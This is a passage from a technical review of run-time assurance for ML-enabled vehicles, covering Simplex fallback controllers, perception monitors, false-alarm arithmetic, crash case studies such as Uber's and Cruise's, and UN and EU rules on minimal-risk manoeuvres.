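A sudden change of controller can also jolt the vehicle. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) addresses this by combining the two controllers' commands in a weighted sum. In the classical architecture, the main controller has a weight of 1 and the simple controller a weight of 0, and a switch swaps the two values. Intermediate weights make the transition smoother. However, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command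 sends the vehicle straight into it. The proof for the simple controller does not cover mixed commands, so a mixed command needs its own check against R.

### The neural simplex architecture

In the original Simplex architecture, once the system switches to the simple controller, the high-performance controller stays off until somebody re-enables it. Phan and colleagues extend the design to neural controllers. Their decision module can return control to the network, and the system retrains the network while the simple controller is in control.

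Phan and colleagues' main case study is a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 fixed obstacles. It has 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a maximum braking rate of 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 m to stop. It must stay at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and they add 1 cm for objects that protrude between the sensor beams. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

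After a switch, the simple controller brakes the rover to a stop, turns it toward a randomly chosen safe direction and drives on. The network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This threshold includes an extra 0.4 m, the distance the rover can cover in five decision periods, to prevent the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

While the simple controller drives, the network keeps proposing commands, but they have no effect on the rover. The software simulates what each command would have done and uses the results to retrain the network, with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the rover outside the recoverable region. The retrained network doesn't need its own safety proof, because the decision module still checks every command.

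The decision module switched to the simple controller in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the safety switch in 1,000 runs. Before retraining, the network produced an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining updates, those counts were 8 and 970. Continuing the original training for three million more steps improved the network less than retraining did.

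The simple controller kept the rover safe but took a long time. In the 456 runs with a switch, it controlled the rover for almost 16 seconds on average, longer than the 14 seconds that an average run by the network lasted before retraining.

A second experiment, with a controller that balances a pole, compared two ways to train such a network. When the training software replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained only on the replacement, the networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When it kept the bad commands as training examples and penalised them, the networks produced none. A fallback that silently corrects a network's commands can therefore remove examples the network needs for training.

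In all of these experiments, the network chooses commands and does not interpret images. The rover's distance sensors measure the obstacles without ML, and the obstacles don't move. Ferreira and colleagues think adapting the architecture to ML perception would be very valuable but difficult.

### When the state comes from the flagged component

The decision module needs the current state s to calculate which states the vehicle can reach. In a car that relies on ML perception, part of s comes from the detector. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state. They note that a system with incomplete observations can usually reconstruct the state from past states and commands, but that this is error-prone.

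Suppose the detector in the running example has missed the pedestrian, and the nearest object on its list is a parked car 120 m ahead. The decision module calculates that hard braking would easily stop the car in time, so it leaves the main controller in charge. Its calculation is correct for the wrong input it received, and it will reach the same answer at every period until the collision. Traditional safety monitors share this weakness because, according to Ferreira and colleagues, the monitors check the system's decisions but often rely on the state estimate from perception without checking it.

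A flag only indicates that s may be wrong. One remedy is to measure the necessary part of the state with a separate sensor channel. In the design by Forrai and colleagues, the backup controller has its own sensors, of which at least two of three must work. If the safety channel fails, a diagnostic component triggers an emergency manoeuvre by the main controller.

Like an ensemble of detectors, the backup sensors help only if they do not all fail together. In *TIGARS*, a project on the safety of autonomous road vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend using different kinds of components but warn against assuming that they fail independently. They advise engineers to estimate from experiments, where possible, how correlated the failures are.

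The system can also replace the single state s with a set S of all states compatible with the evidence. The main controller may then continue only if Reach(s′, a, Δ) ⊆ R for every state s′ in S. If the detector's distance estimate may be wrong by up to 5 m, the module treats a pedestrian reported at 40 m as being at 35 m. Assuming no brake delay, it would switch at a reported distance of 21 m instead of 16 m. The extra caution has little effect on normal driving.

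But if the flag means the detector may have missed somebody, S must include a pedestrian anywhere in the detector's field of view, including 5 m ahead. No car could stop for that pedestrian from 50 km/h, so the condition fails immediately and every flag causes a takeover. Combining the two remedies shrinks S. If lidar shows the lane is clear for 30 m, the module can rule out anyone standing closer. The car could then continue at 50 km/h for the moment, provided nobody steps into the lane.

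### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

An aircraft taxiing along a runway can measure its state in several ways without a neural network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a system in which a network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and this estimate guides the steering. Collins Aerospace and its partners built the demonstration on Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing. The safety requirements were to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to minimise unnecessary stops.

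Four monitors observe the network or the aircraft. The preferred one integrates GPS velocity to estimate how far the aircraft has moved from the centre line. The second finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses this second estimate when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and to reset the GPS position. The third integrates measured acceleration, and the system uses it when neither of the first two is available.

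This order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. A constant GPS velocity error of 0.05 m/s would produce a position error of 3 m after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would produce one of 18 m in the same time, because the system integrates acceleration twice to get position. The inertial monitor can therefore cover only a short gap.

The fourth is an out-of-distribution monitor for the camera images. It is meant to help the system decide when it can resume normal operation after slowing or stopping, and it does not supply a position.

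A monitor selector chooses the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, based on the aircraft's current distance from the centre line and its predicted distance at the point where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, which avoids some unnecessary stops. Cofer's team automatically generated both the selector and the manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both components meet those specifications.

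To provoke errors, the team trained the network poorly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. Cofer shows that the monitors intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the safety system prevented every runway exit that the network would have caused in the simulated tests.

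Ferreira and colleagues do not give the number of runs, which limits what one can conclude from the perfect score. With 30 runs and no exits, for example, the true exit rate could still be as high as about 10%. The tests also concentrated on one cause of error, unfamiliar light. Changes in light can affect the conventional vision monitor but not GPS or inertial sensors.

The task also suits the architecture unusually well because the safety condition depends mainly on one distance, and a database supplies the location of the runway's edges. However, the three position monitors would not detect another aircraft standing on the runway.

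### Bounding the behaviour whatever the cause

The best argument for intervening in control is that a small verified component can limit the vehicle's behaviour without diagnosing the ML error. If a separate sensor measures the distance to a pedestrian, the braking calculation is the same whether fog, an unfamiliar coat or an attack caused the detector's error. Most perception-level repairs, by contrast, work only against particular threats.

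Such a component can also act without a flag from an ML monitor. Cofer's system slows or halts the aircraft based on its measured position on the runway, even if the network is confident and its input looks normal. This can catch errors that a monitor of the network would miss.

Ground-collision avoidance systems in military jets predict the aircraft's path over the terrain. If the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

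The braking controller is also easier to verify, because engineers can write down what it has to do and test it against that description. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) argues that current methods cannot verify or certify aircraft systems with learned components. Its approach allows the network to behave unexpectedly, as long as the surrounding architecture prevents this from affecting safety.

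Separating the safety controller from the control algorithms can also make updates cheaper. Forrai and colleagues point out that developers can test new control algorithms on an existing vehicle without certifying the safety controller again. Cofer describes a similar goal for ASTM F3269, the standard his design follows, which is for limiting the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues discuss the standard's second revision.

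Some of this work has moved beyond simulation. Ancel (2024) describes drone flights in which onboard software detected and assessed hazards and commanded manoeuvres in response. The software used run-time assurance, which means monitoring a system during operation and intervening when necessary.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings are correct. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², the car in the running example needs 48 m to stop instead of 12 m. A decision module that still assumed a dry road would switch far too late. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the vehicle's modelled and actual behaviour to future work.

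### Simple controllers for complex scenes

Ferreira and colleagues object that it is often hard to design a simple controller that does not need ML to estimate the state. They argue that for pedestrian detection in uncontrolled surroundings, only ML provides the necessary information. Complex vehicles that rely on vision therefore tend to fall back on a human driver or emergency braking, either of which can be dangerous in some situations.

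Cofer raises the related question of whether engineers can define monitors and backup functions that are easier to verify than the network. Engineers could do this for taxiing. His proposed design for a later collision-avoidance project includes ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions, and relies on assumptions about how other aircraft behave. Pedestrians do not broadcast their positions, and their movements are harder to bound than those of aircraft.

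The objection is weaker for a pedestrian already standing in the lane, whom lidar can locate without ML. A pedestrian at the kerb is harder to handle because they may step into the lane while the car is braking. Hard braking from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.6 m in that time. A controller without object recognition can't tell a person from a post or a bin, so to guarantee safety it would have to slow down for every such object near the lane.

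The three manoeuvres that Forrai and colleagues propose also need different amounts of perception. To stop in its own lane, the car must measure its speed, the shape of the lane and the free distance ahead. To reach the emergency lane, it must also find that lane and check for vehicles beside and behind it. Driving to a garage requires most of the perception that normal driving does. A fallback that preserves more of the trip is therefore harder to keep simple.

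Designers can give the fallback its own ML model, trained on different data or connected to different sensors. This allows more capable manoeuvres, but the fallback is no longer a simple component that engineers can fully verify. As in an ensemble, both models can also make the same mistake.

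## When is braking or stopping itself dangerous?

Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may not minimise the likelihood of a collision, yet most fallbacks end with a stationary car, and designers often treat a stationary car as a safe one. BSI, the British standards body, has also added stopping to its definition of a minimal risk condition, the state that a minimal-risk manoeuvre aims for. In January 2020 BSI defined it as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, which left open whether the vehicle had to stop. By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) had changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

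### How much road a stop takes

A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads without the driver's input. Its formula for reacting to a car that cuts in assumes braking at 6 m/s² and adds 0.35 seconds. For a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the regulation sets a target of no more than 4 m/s².

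| Speed | Distance covered per second | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Braking distance at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 16 m | 24 m |
| 100 km/h | 28 m | 64 m | 96 m |
| 130 km/h | 36 m | 109 m | 163 m |

These distances leave out any delay. Waiting 0.35 seconds at full speed adds 5 m at 50 km/h and 13 m at 130 km/h.

Hard braking can also injure the people inside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² when passengers may be standing or unrestrained, but allows the vehicle to exceed this in an emergency. A shuttle that kept to the limit would need 40 m to stop from 50 km/h, the full distance to the pedestrian in the running example. Its designers therefore have to decide what level of confidence the system needs before it brakes hard enough to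 throw standing passengers forward.

### The traffic behind

Suppose two cars are driving at 50 km/h and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least 21 m, the distance the second car covers in those 1.5 seconds. If the gap is only 14 m, the second car runs into the first at 32 km/h. At 130 km/h, the same reaction time requires a gap of 54 m.

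Regulation 157 requires an automated car at 50 km/h to stay at least 20.8 m behind the car in front, but this requirement does not apply to a human driver following the automated car, who may be closer.

Gentle braking is much easier for the following driver to handle. If the front car slows at 2 m/s² and the second driver again reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 3.4 m before the speeds match. This is another reason to start with gentle deceleration when a flag is doubtful.

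A car that has stopped in its lane can still be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 100 km/h needs 106 m to react and stop. If fog has reduced visibility to 100 m, that driver will still be moving at about 31 km/h when they hit the stopped car. Fog is one of the conditions most likely to trigger a flag, so an automated car may tend to stop when other drivers are least able to see it.

### False alarms at ten images a second

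A monitor that checks ten images a second checks 36,000 an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for an ML monitor, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

If false alarms were independent, waiting for two flags in a row would reduce them from 36 an hour to about one every 28 hours, and waiting for three to about one every 28,000 hours. That reduction would seem well worth the delay, since the third flag arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, in which time a car moves 3 m at 50 km/h and 7 m at 130 km/h.

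The monitor's errors are not independent and tend to come in bursts. A car at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, so the next image contains the same low sun and the same shadow under the bridge, and the monitor processes it with the same fixed network. Random pixel noise changes from one image to the next, but it causes only some of the errors.

Suppose that after one false flag there is a 90% chance that the next image also triggers one. The 36 flags an hour would then come in about 3.6 bursts, averaging ten flags each, and about 2.9 of those bursts would last for at least three images. To limit false reactions to one in 28 hours, the system would have to wait for about 45 flags in a row. That would take 4.4 seconds, and the car in the running example would travel 61 m in that time, well past the pedestrian.

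Waiting for several flags in a row also weakens the response to real errors. If a monitor flags each bad image with a probability of 80%, and those detections are independent, it flags the first three bad images in a row only 51% of the time. Correlation between detections raises that percentage because a monitor that catches an error once tends to catch it again, but it also means that a monitor that misses the error once tends to keep missing it.

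Checking against a second sensor can reduce false alarms without a long wait, but two channels can also disagree when neither has failed.

### When the checker is less precise than the planner

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, study this kind of disagreement in a common safety design. A commander subsystem perceives the scene and plans a path. A monitor subsystem uses its own sensor processing to calculate the free space, the area where the car can drive without a collision. A checker passes the commander's path to the actuators only if all of it lies inside the monitor's free space. Otherwise, the checker blocks the path and a backup system takes over.

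The monitor is meant to be simpler than the commander, so it is often less precise. Suppose a parked van sticks out 0.8 m into a lane 3.5 m wide. The commander measures this correctly and steers a car 1.9 m wide through the middle of the remaining 2.7 m, leaving 0.4 m on each side. The monitor places the edge of the van half a metre too far into the lane. The planned path overlaps the monitor's estimate of the van's position, so the checker rejects the path although it is safe. Mehmed and colleagues point out that frequent rejections reduce availability, and that sudden braking in response can cause a rear-end collision.

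Their solution is to send the monitor's free space to the commander before it plans, so that the commander plans within the intersection, the area that both subsystems mark as free. In the example, this area is 2.2 m wide, so the car still fits, with 0.15 m on each side, and would presumably slow down. The checker accepts the path because it always lies inside the monitor's free space. An error in the monitor's free space can't lead a working commander into an obstacle, since the intersection can only remove space from the commander's own map. The drawback is a more cautious and less comfortable drive.

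Mehmed and colleagues also proved that no false alarms occur in an abstract model. They used k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k consecutive steps, it also holds for the next one. As long as the commander works correctly, the system produces the ideal path unless the monitor has failed, in which case it produces a different safe path or none.

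The proof assumes that two working subsystems can always find a path that satisfies both. If the monitor placed the edge of the van 1.7 m into the lane, only 1.8 m would remain and the car would not fit. Such a monitor is faulty under the model's definition, but on the road the result is the same as a false alarm, because the backup takes over unnecessarily. The model also treats sensor data and free space as abstract objects, so it does not show how often a real monitor would be this imprecise. It does not cover missed errors. Even so, the design deals with the disagreement before the car has to brake, which counting successive flags cannot do.

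### Crashes and blocked streets

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her movement history, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

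The way Uber's system was designed to react made the outcome worse. The system recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the collision was unavoidable, and in that case the system was designed only to slow gradually and sound a warning. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking while its system was driving. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the hazard, it would have slowed from about 69 km/h to about 25 km/h before hitting the pedestrian, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force. The NTSB named the distracted safety operator as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later removed the one-second delay.

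In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her about 6 m while pulling over. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the path of the car, which braked but still hit her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise commissioned to investigate, found that the car had wrongly registered a side impact and had lost track of the woman, who was underneath it. The software's response to a side impact was to pull over to the edge of the road, and the car reached roughly 12 km/h as it did so.

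The Cruise car's perception system misjudged the impact, but the car also had no check for a person underneath before it moved again. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a collision. In most traffic, the roadside is a better place to stop than the middle of a lane, but a rule that always prefers the roadside is dangerous when a person is under the car.

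Unexpected braking is more common but harder to trace to a cause. In February 2022 the US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers reported that the cars braked sharply without warning while driver assistance was on, sometimes repeatedly on one trip. Such complaints rarely show whether the software detected an object that wasn't there or reacted too strongly to a real one. In 2024 the agency began investigating Zoox, a robotaxi company, after two collisions in which motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to update their software.

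Stopping can also disrupt traffic without causing a collision. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in these requests delayed the answers.

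Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car at one dark junction, but the power cut affected the whole fleet. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, 100 cars are waiting after ten minutes. Heavy fog or a faulty software update could cause a similar queue, which tests on a single vehicle would not reveal.

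### Handing over to a person

Handing control to the driver avoids the stop if the driver is ready. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet and responded faster in urgent situations.

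In the running example, the car is 2 m from the pedestrian after 2.7 seconds. Even hard braking would have had to begin 0.7 seconds earlier.

Studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first action on the steering wheel or pedals, which may not be the right one. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers resume control when they felt ready. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds for those who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds.

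Handover therefore suits predictable problems, such as a motorway exit or forecast fog. For a missed pedestrian, the system has to brake first and then ask the driver to take over.

The requirements for checking the driver in Regulation 157 show how much time this kind of system is expected to have. The system may count the driver as available if at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds without a response it must ask the driver to take over. A driver who falls asleep just after the last confirmation could go 45 seconds before this request, during which the car would cover 1.6 km at 130 km/h.

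A remote operator is even less suited to reacting quickly. The EU rules for fully automated vehicles do not allow remote operators to drive, but they can request a minimal-risk manoeuvre or, once the vehicle has stopped, confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes.

### What the rules require of a minimal-risk manoeuvre

Regulation 157 applies only to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, so the street in the running example is outside its scope. When the system detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the requirements, it must immediately signal the driver to take over. In the meantime it keeps driving and may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless the situation requires it.

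If the driver does not respond, the minimal-risk manoeuvre can begin no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It must stop the car where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. Systems approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. The hazard lights come on, and once it has stopped, the car may not move off again without manual input.

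At 130 km/h the car covers 361 m in those 10 seconds and then needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². Over the full 19 seconds, the system has to keep the car in its lane and away from other traffic. This works well if one of several sensors has failed. It is much harder to justify if the flag means that the main ML perception component may be missing vehicles, because the system needs that component until the car stops.

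The United Nations regulation allows an immediate minimal-risk manoeuvre, and harder braking, after a severe failure. A single failed sensor counts as severe only when something else also threatens safe operation. Its examples of failures are sensor faults and missing data for calculating the path, which fit broken hardware better than a working camera whose image the model interprets incorrectly. Under separate rules for an imminent collision, the system may brake with full force, and it continues driving once the danger has passed.

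Fully automated vehicles cannot rely on a driver, so the European Commission rules require them to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre when they reach the limits of their operational design domain or when a failure prevents them from driving. The target deceleration is again no more than 4 m/s², and the vehicle must stop "in the safest possible place". For lesser faults, it only has to respond safely.

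The legal consequence of a flag depends on the type of monitor. Fog is one of the design-domain conditions that the vehicle must recognise, so the vehicle must stop if a design-domain monitor detects fog beyond the permitted limit. An out-of-distribution flag in permitted weather does not automatically require a stop, and the manufacturer has to argue that its chosen reaction is safe.

The rules also require a vehicle to aim to stop after an accident and then perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The Cruise car's attempt to pull over was such a manoeuvre. The general duty to minimise risk to road users would count against moving a car with a person underneath, but the provision on accidents does not mention this situation.

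The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the general requirements for the manoeuvre unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, including one on false alarms. A parking vehicle that wrongly appears to have left its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error, may continue immediately once it confirms that it is inside. This tolerance is easier to defend in a car park, at no more than 30 km/h, than it would be on a motorway.

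A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems is close to taking effect but is not in force as of October 2026. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It becomes binding on the countries that accept it unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

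According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the new regulation relies less on fixed pass/fail tests than on monitoring vehicles in use and on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. It replaces "minimal risk" with "mitigated risk condition". Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation determines when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The guidance lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space as possible outcomes.

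This freedom makes sense, because the best place to stop depends on the road and on what still works. It also makes bad stops harder to count. In April 2026 SAE, an association of vehicle engineers, proposed new wording for the duty to report failures to reach the condition. According to the proposal's rationale, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe location, and the regulation does not define an unsafe location. They also need not report conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre.

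## Which reaction fits which error?

If the detector reports a pedestrian who is not there, the system should discard the report to avoid braking for nothing. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no report to discard, and the car may need to brake. The same flag can indicate either error. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) models how perception errors lead to failures of the whole vehicle. In that model, a false detection can trigger an emergency stop, and a missed pedestrian can leave the car driving on without slowing.

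Engineers often call a false detection a ghost. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives definitions of safety-critical ghosts and misses from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving. A ghost is safety-critical if the perceived scene is dangerous under the model's rules and the real scene is not. A miss is safety-critical in the reverse case. Both definitions also cover wrong positions and wrong classes. If the detector in the running example places the pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the lane, the error is a safety-critical miss, even though the detector found the person. Discarding that detection would remove the only sign that somebody is nearby.

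The review also describes a test by Salay and colleagues that compares the driving actions that are safe in the perceived scene with those that are safe in the real one. Suppose the pedestrian is standing in the lane 25 m ahead, but the detector places them on the pavement. Keeping speed, braking gently and braking hard all look safe, although only hard braking is. The error is dangerous because it makes unsafe actions look acceptable. A ghost makes safe actions look unacceptable, so the test treats it as harmless unless the calculation includes the traffic behind. Treating a ghost as harmless is too lenient, because sudden braking can itself cause a collision.

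### An emergency brake that ignores unfamiliar objects

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system in which a flag prevents braking. SMIRK assists a human driver and runs only in a simulator, on an otherwise empty country road in daylight. Its radar tracks objects ahead. If an object would collide with the car within 4 seconds, an ML detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the detector finds one, an out-of-distribution monitor examines the part of the image around the detection. SMIRK brakes only if the monitor accepts the image and the detection passes a few simple rules for physical plausibility, and it always brakes at full force.

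The monitor is an autoencoder that rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK measures the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. If the difference exceeds 0.004, SMIRK cancels the braking request. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, whatever later images show. The monitor examines only objects that the detector has labelled as pedestrians, so it can prevent braking but cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed.

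The system is designed this way because a driver is present. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated unnecessary braking as slightly less severe but almost impossible to control, because the driver cannot counteract it.

Controllability has a large effect on such ratings. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, includes a scenario in which a person crosses 33 m ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. Human experts judged this easily controllable and assigned it level B on the automotive safety integrity scale, which runs from A to D, the strictest. A language model overlooked the remaining distance and the driver's chance to intervene, and assigned D. Much of the experts' reason for choosing B does not apply to a car without a driver.

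Borg and colleagues tested the monitor with simple geometric shapes, including cylinders in the development images and keeping spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids for testing. SMIRK never braked in 13 simulated drives with one of these shapes on a collision course with the car, or in 13 repetitions with slightly varied speeds and positions. In 25 drives with a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking as soon as the radar predicted a collision within 4 seconds, and it avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 m or 20 m from the car, so even immediate braking came too late.

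The results on stored images are less favourable. The table covers the 158,066 verification images within 80 m. A detection counts as false if its box overlaps too little with the correct one, so a few of the false detections are real pedestrians whose boxes fit badly.

| | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
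| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The monitor removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for every false one. All the misses it added were within 50 m, where the car has the least time to react. Of the verification images, 97% contained a pedestrian, and the ratio on a real road would depend on how often pedestrians and other objects appear there.

The verification images showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, and 2,546 of the 2,762 wrongly rejected detections were of the construction worker. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, which probably explains much of the difference. Such a monitor is meant to flag unfamiliar clothing, but in SMIRK the flag prevents the car from braking for the person wearing it.

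Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but it is doubtful that it met one of them. Under their specification, the system may miss a pedestrian in at most one image of a five-image sequence, and at most 1% of sequences may fail this condition. Their results table gives the limit as 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences failed, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

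### Braking when the monitor raises a flag

Other designs can respond to a flag by stopping the vehicle. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes safety monitors that block a potentially hazardous ML output and then switch to a more trustworthy component or stop the car on the shoulder. Cofer's taxiing system slows or halts the aircraft when its measured position is too far from the centre line.

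SMIRK and these designs all block a suspect output, but they differ in what happens next. When SMIRK cancels a braking request, the driver is still in control, whereas a driverless car that cancelled the same request would keep driving toward the object.

In every SMIRK test drive with a shape, braking on a flag would have been the right reaction for a driverless car, because the radar had already found an object on a collision course. Such a car should avoid hitting a large cube as well as a pedestrian. SMIRK can ignore the cube because its designers assume that other assistance systems handle other obstacles. A veto would be more useful for false radar echoes, which the tests did not include. Metal covers and overhead signs, for example, can produce strong echoes without blocking the car's path.

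The choice between vetoing and braking therefore depends on what other sensors show. If lidar measures a clear lane where the detector reports a pedestrian, the system has a reason to discard the detection. If radar or lidar measures an object there, the object's unfamiliar appearance is a poor reason not to brake.

### Ranking class confusions by what the car does

Sometimes a perception component detects the right number of objects but gets the class wrong. Failure mode and effects analysis is a standard engineering method for ranking such problems before a system goes into use. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes its four steps. Engineers list the ways a component can fail, identify the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by probability and severity, and then address the worst.

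Salay, Angus and Czarnecki adapted this method to ML as classification failure mode and effects analysis (CFMEA). According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), CFMEA identifies the failure modes of perception models and their risk levels. Each failure mode is a confusion between two classes, such as a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist. Analysts trace the wrong label through the planner to the driving action and assess how much harm that action could do.

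*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* defines the central quantity, incurred severity, as the worst-case severity of the action that follows from the perceived scene minus that of the action that follows from the correct scene. Confusing pedestrians and cyclists adds no severity if the car treats them identically, but labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist probably does if the car drives less cautiously near cyclists.

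Suppose engineers rate severity from 0 (no injury) to 3 (death), and the car slows for a pedestrian at the kerb but not for a post. A pedestrian labelled as a post could step out in front of a car at full speed, so the worst case is 3. With the correct label, the car would have slowed and the worst case might be 1. The incurred severity is the difference, 2. A post labelled as a pedestrian makes the car slow unnecessarily, but the incurred severity is close to 0 if it slows gently. The system should therefore treat a flagged box that could be either as a pedestrian, even if a post is more probable.

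A class tree does not provide this ranking. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) builds such a tree from legal, safety and perception requirements, and concludes that the distance between two classes only partly reflects the severity of confusing them. Confusing a motorway with a built-up area, for example, leads to a badly wrong speed. For legal categories, the paper reports only two cases where the system could acceptably fall back on a conservative estimate. Coarsening a label is therefore safe only if the planner has an action that suits everything the coarser label includes.

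To use CFMEA, engineers need to know how the planner reacts to each class, and they may have to repeat the analysis when the planner changes. The case study covered only classification, not missed objects or wrong positions. Its risk figures also depend on how often each situation occurs on real roads, which the engineers have to estimate separately.

### Finding the situations in which an error becomes a hazard

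A wrong label can still lead to the right action. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, look for the situations in which the ML component affects safety. They simulate a system, such as an automatic emergency brake, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Classification errors do not matter in situations where both versions are safe, and a better classifier would not help where both crash. The search for dangerous misclassifications can then concentrate on situations where only the version with the correct classifier is safe.

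The always-wrong classifier is the worst case, and most real errors are shorter. In the running example, a car that needs 23 m to stop can miss the pedestrian in one image at 40 m and still stop after detecting them in the next. At 1.4 m per image, it has room for about 12 missed images in a row. The 12-image glare incident in *Taming Silent Failures* would use up almost all of that margin.

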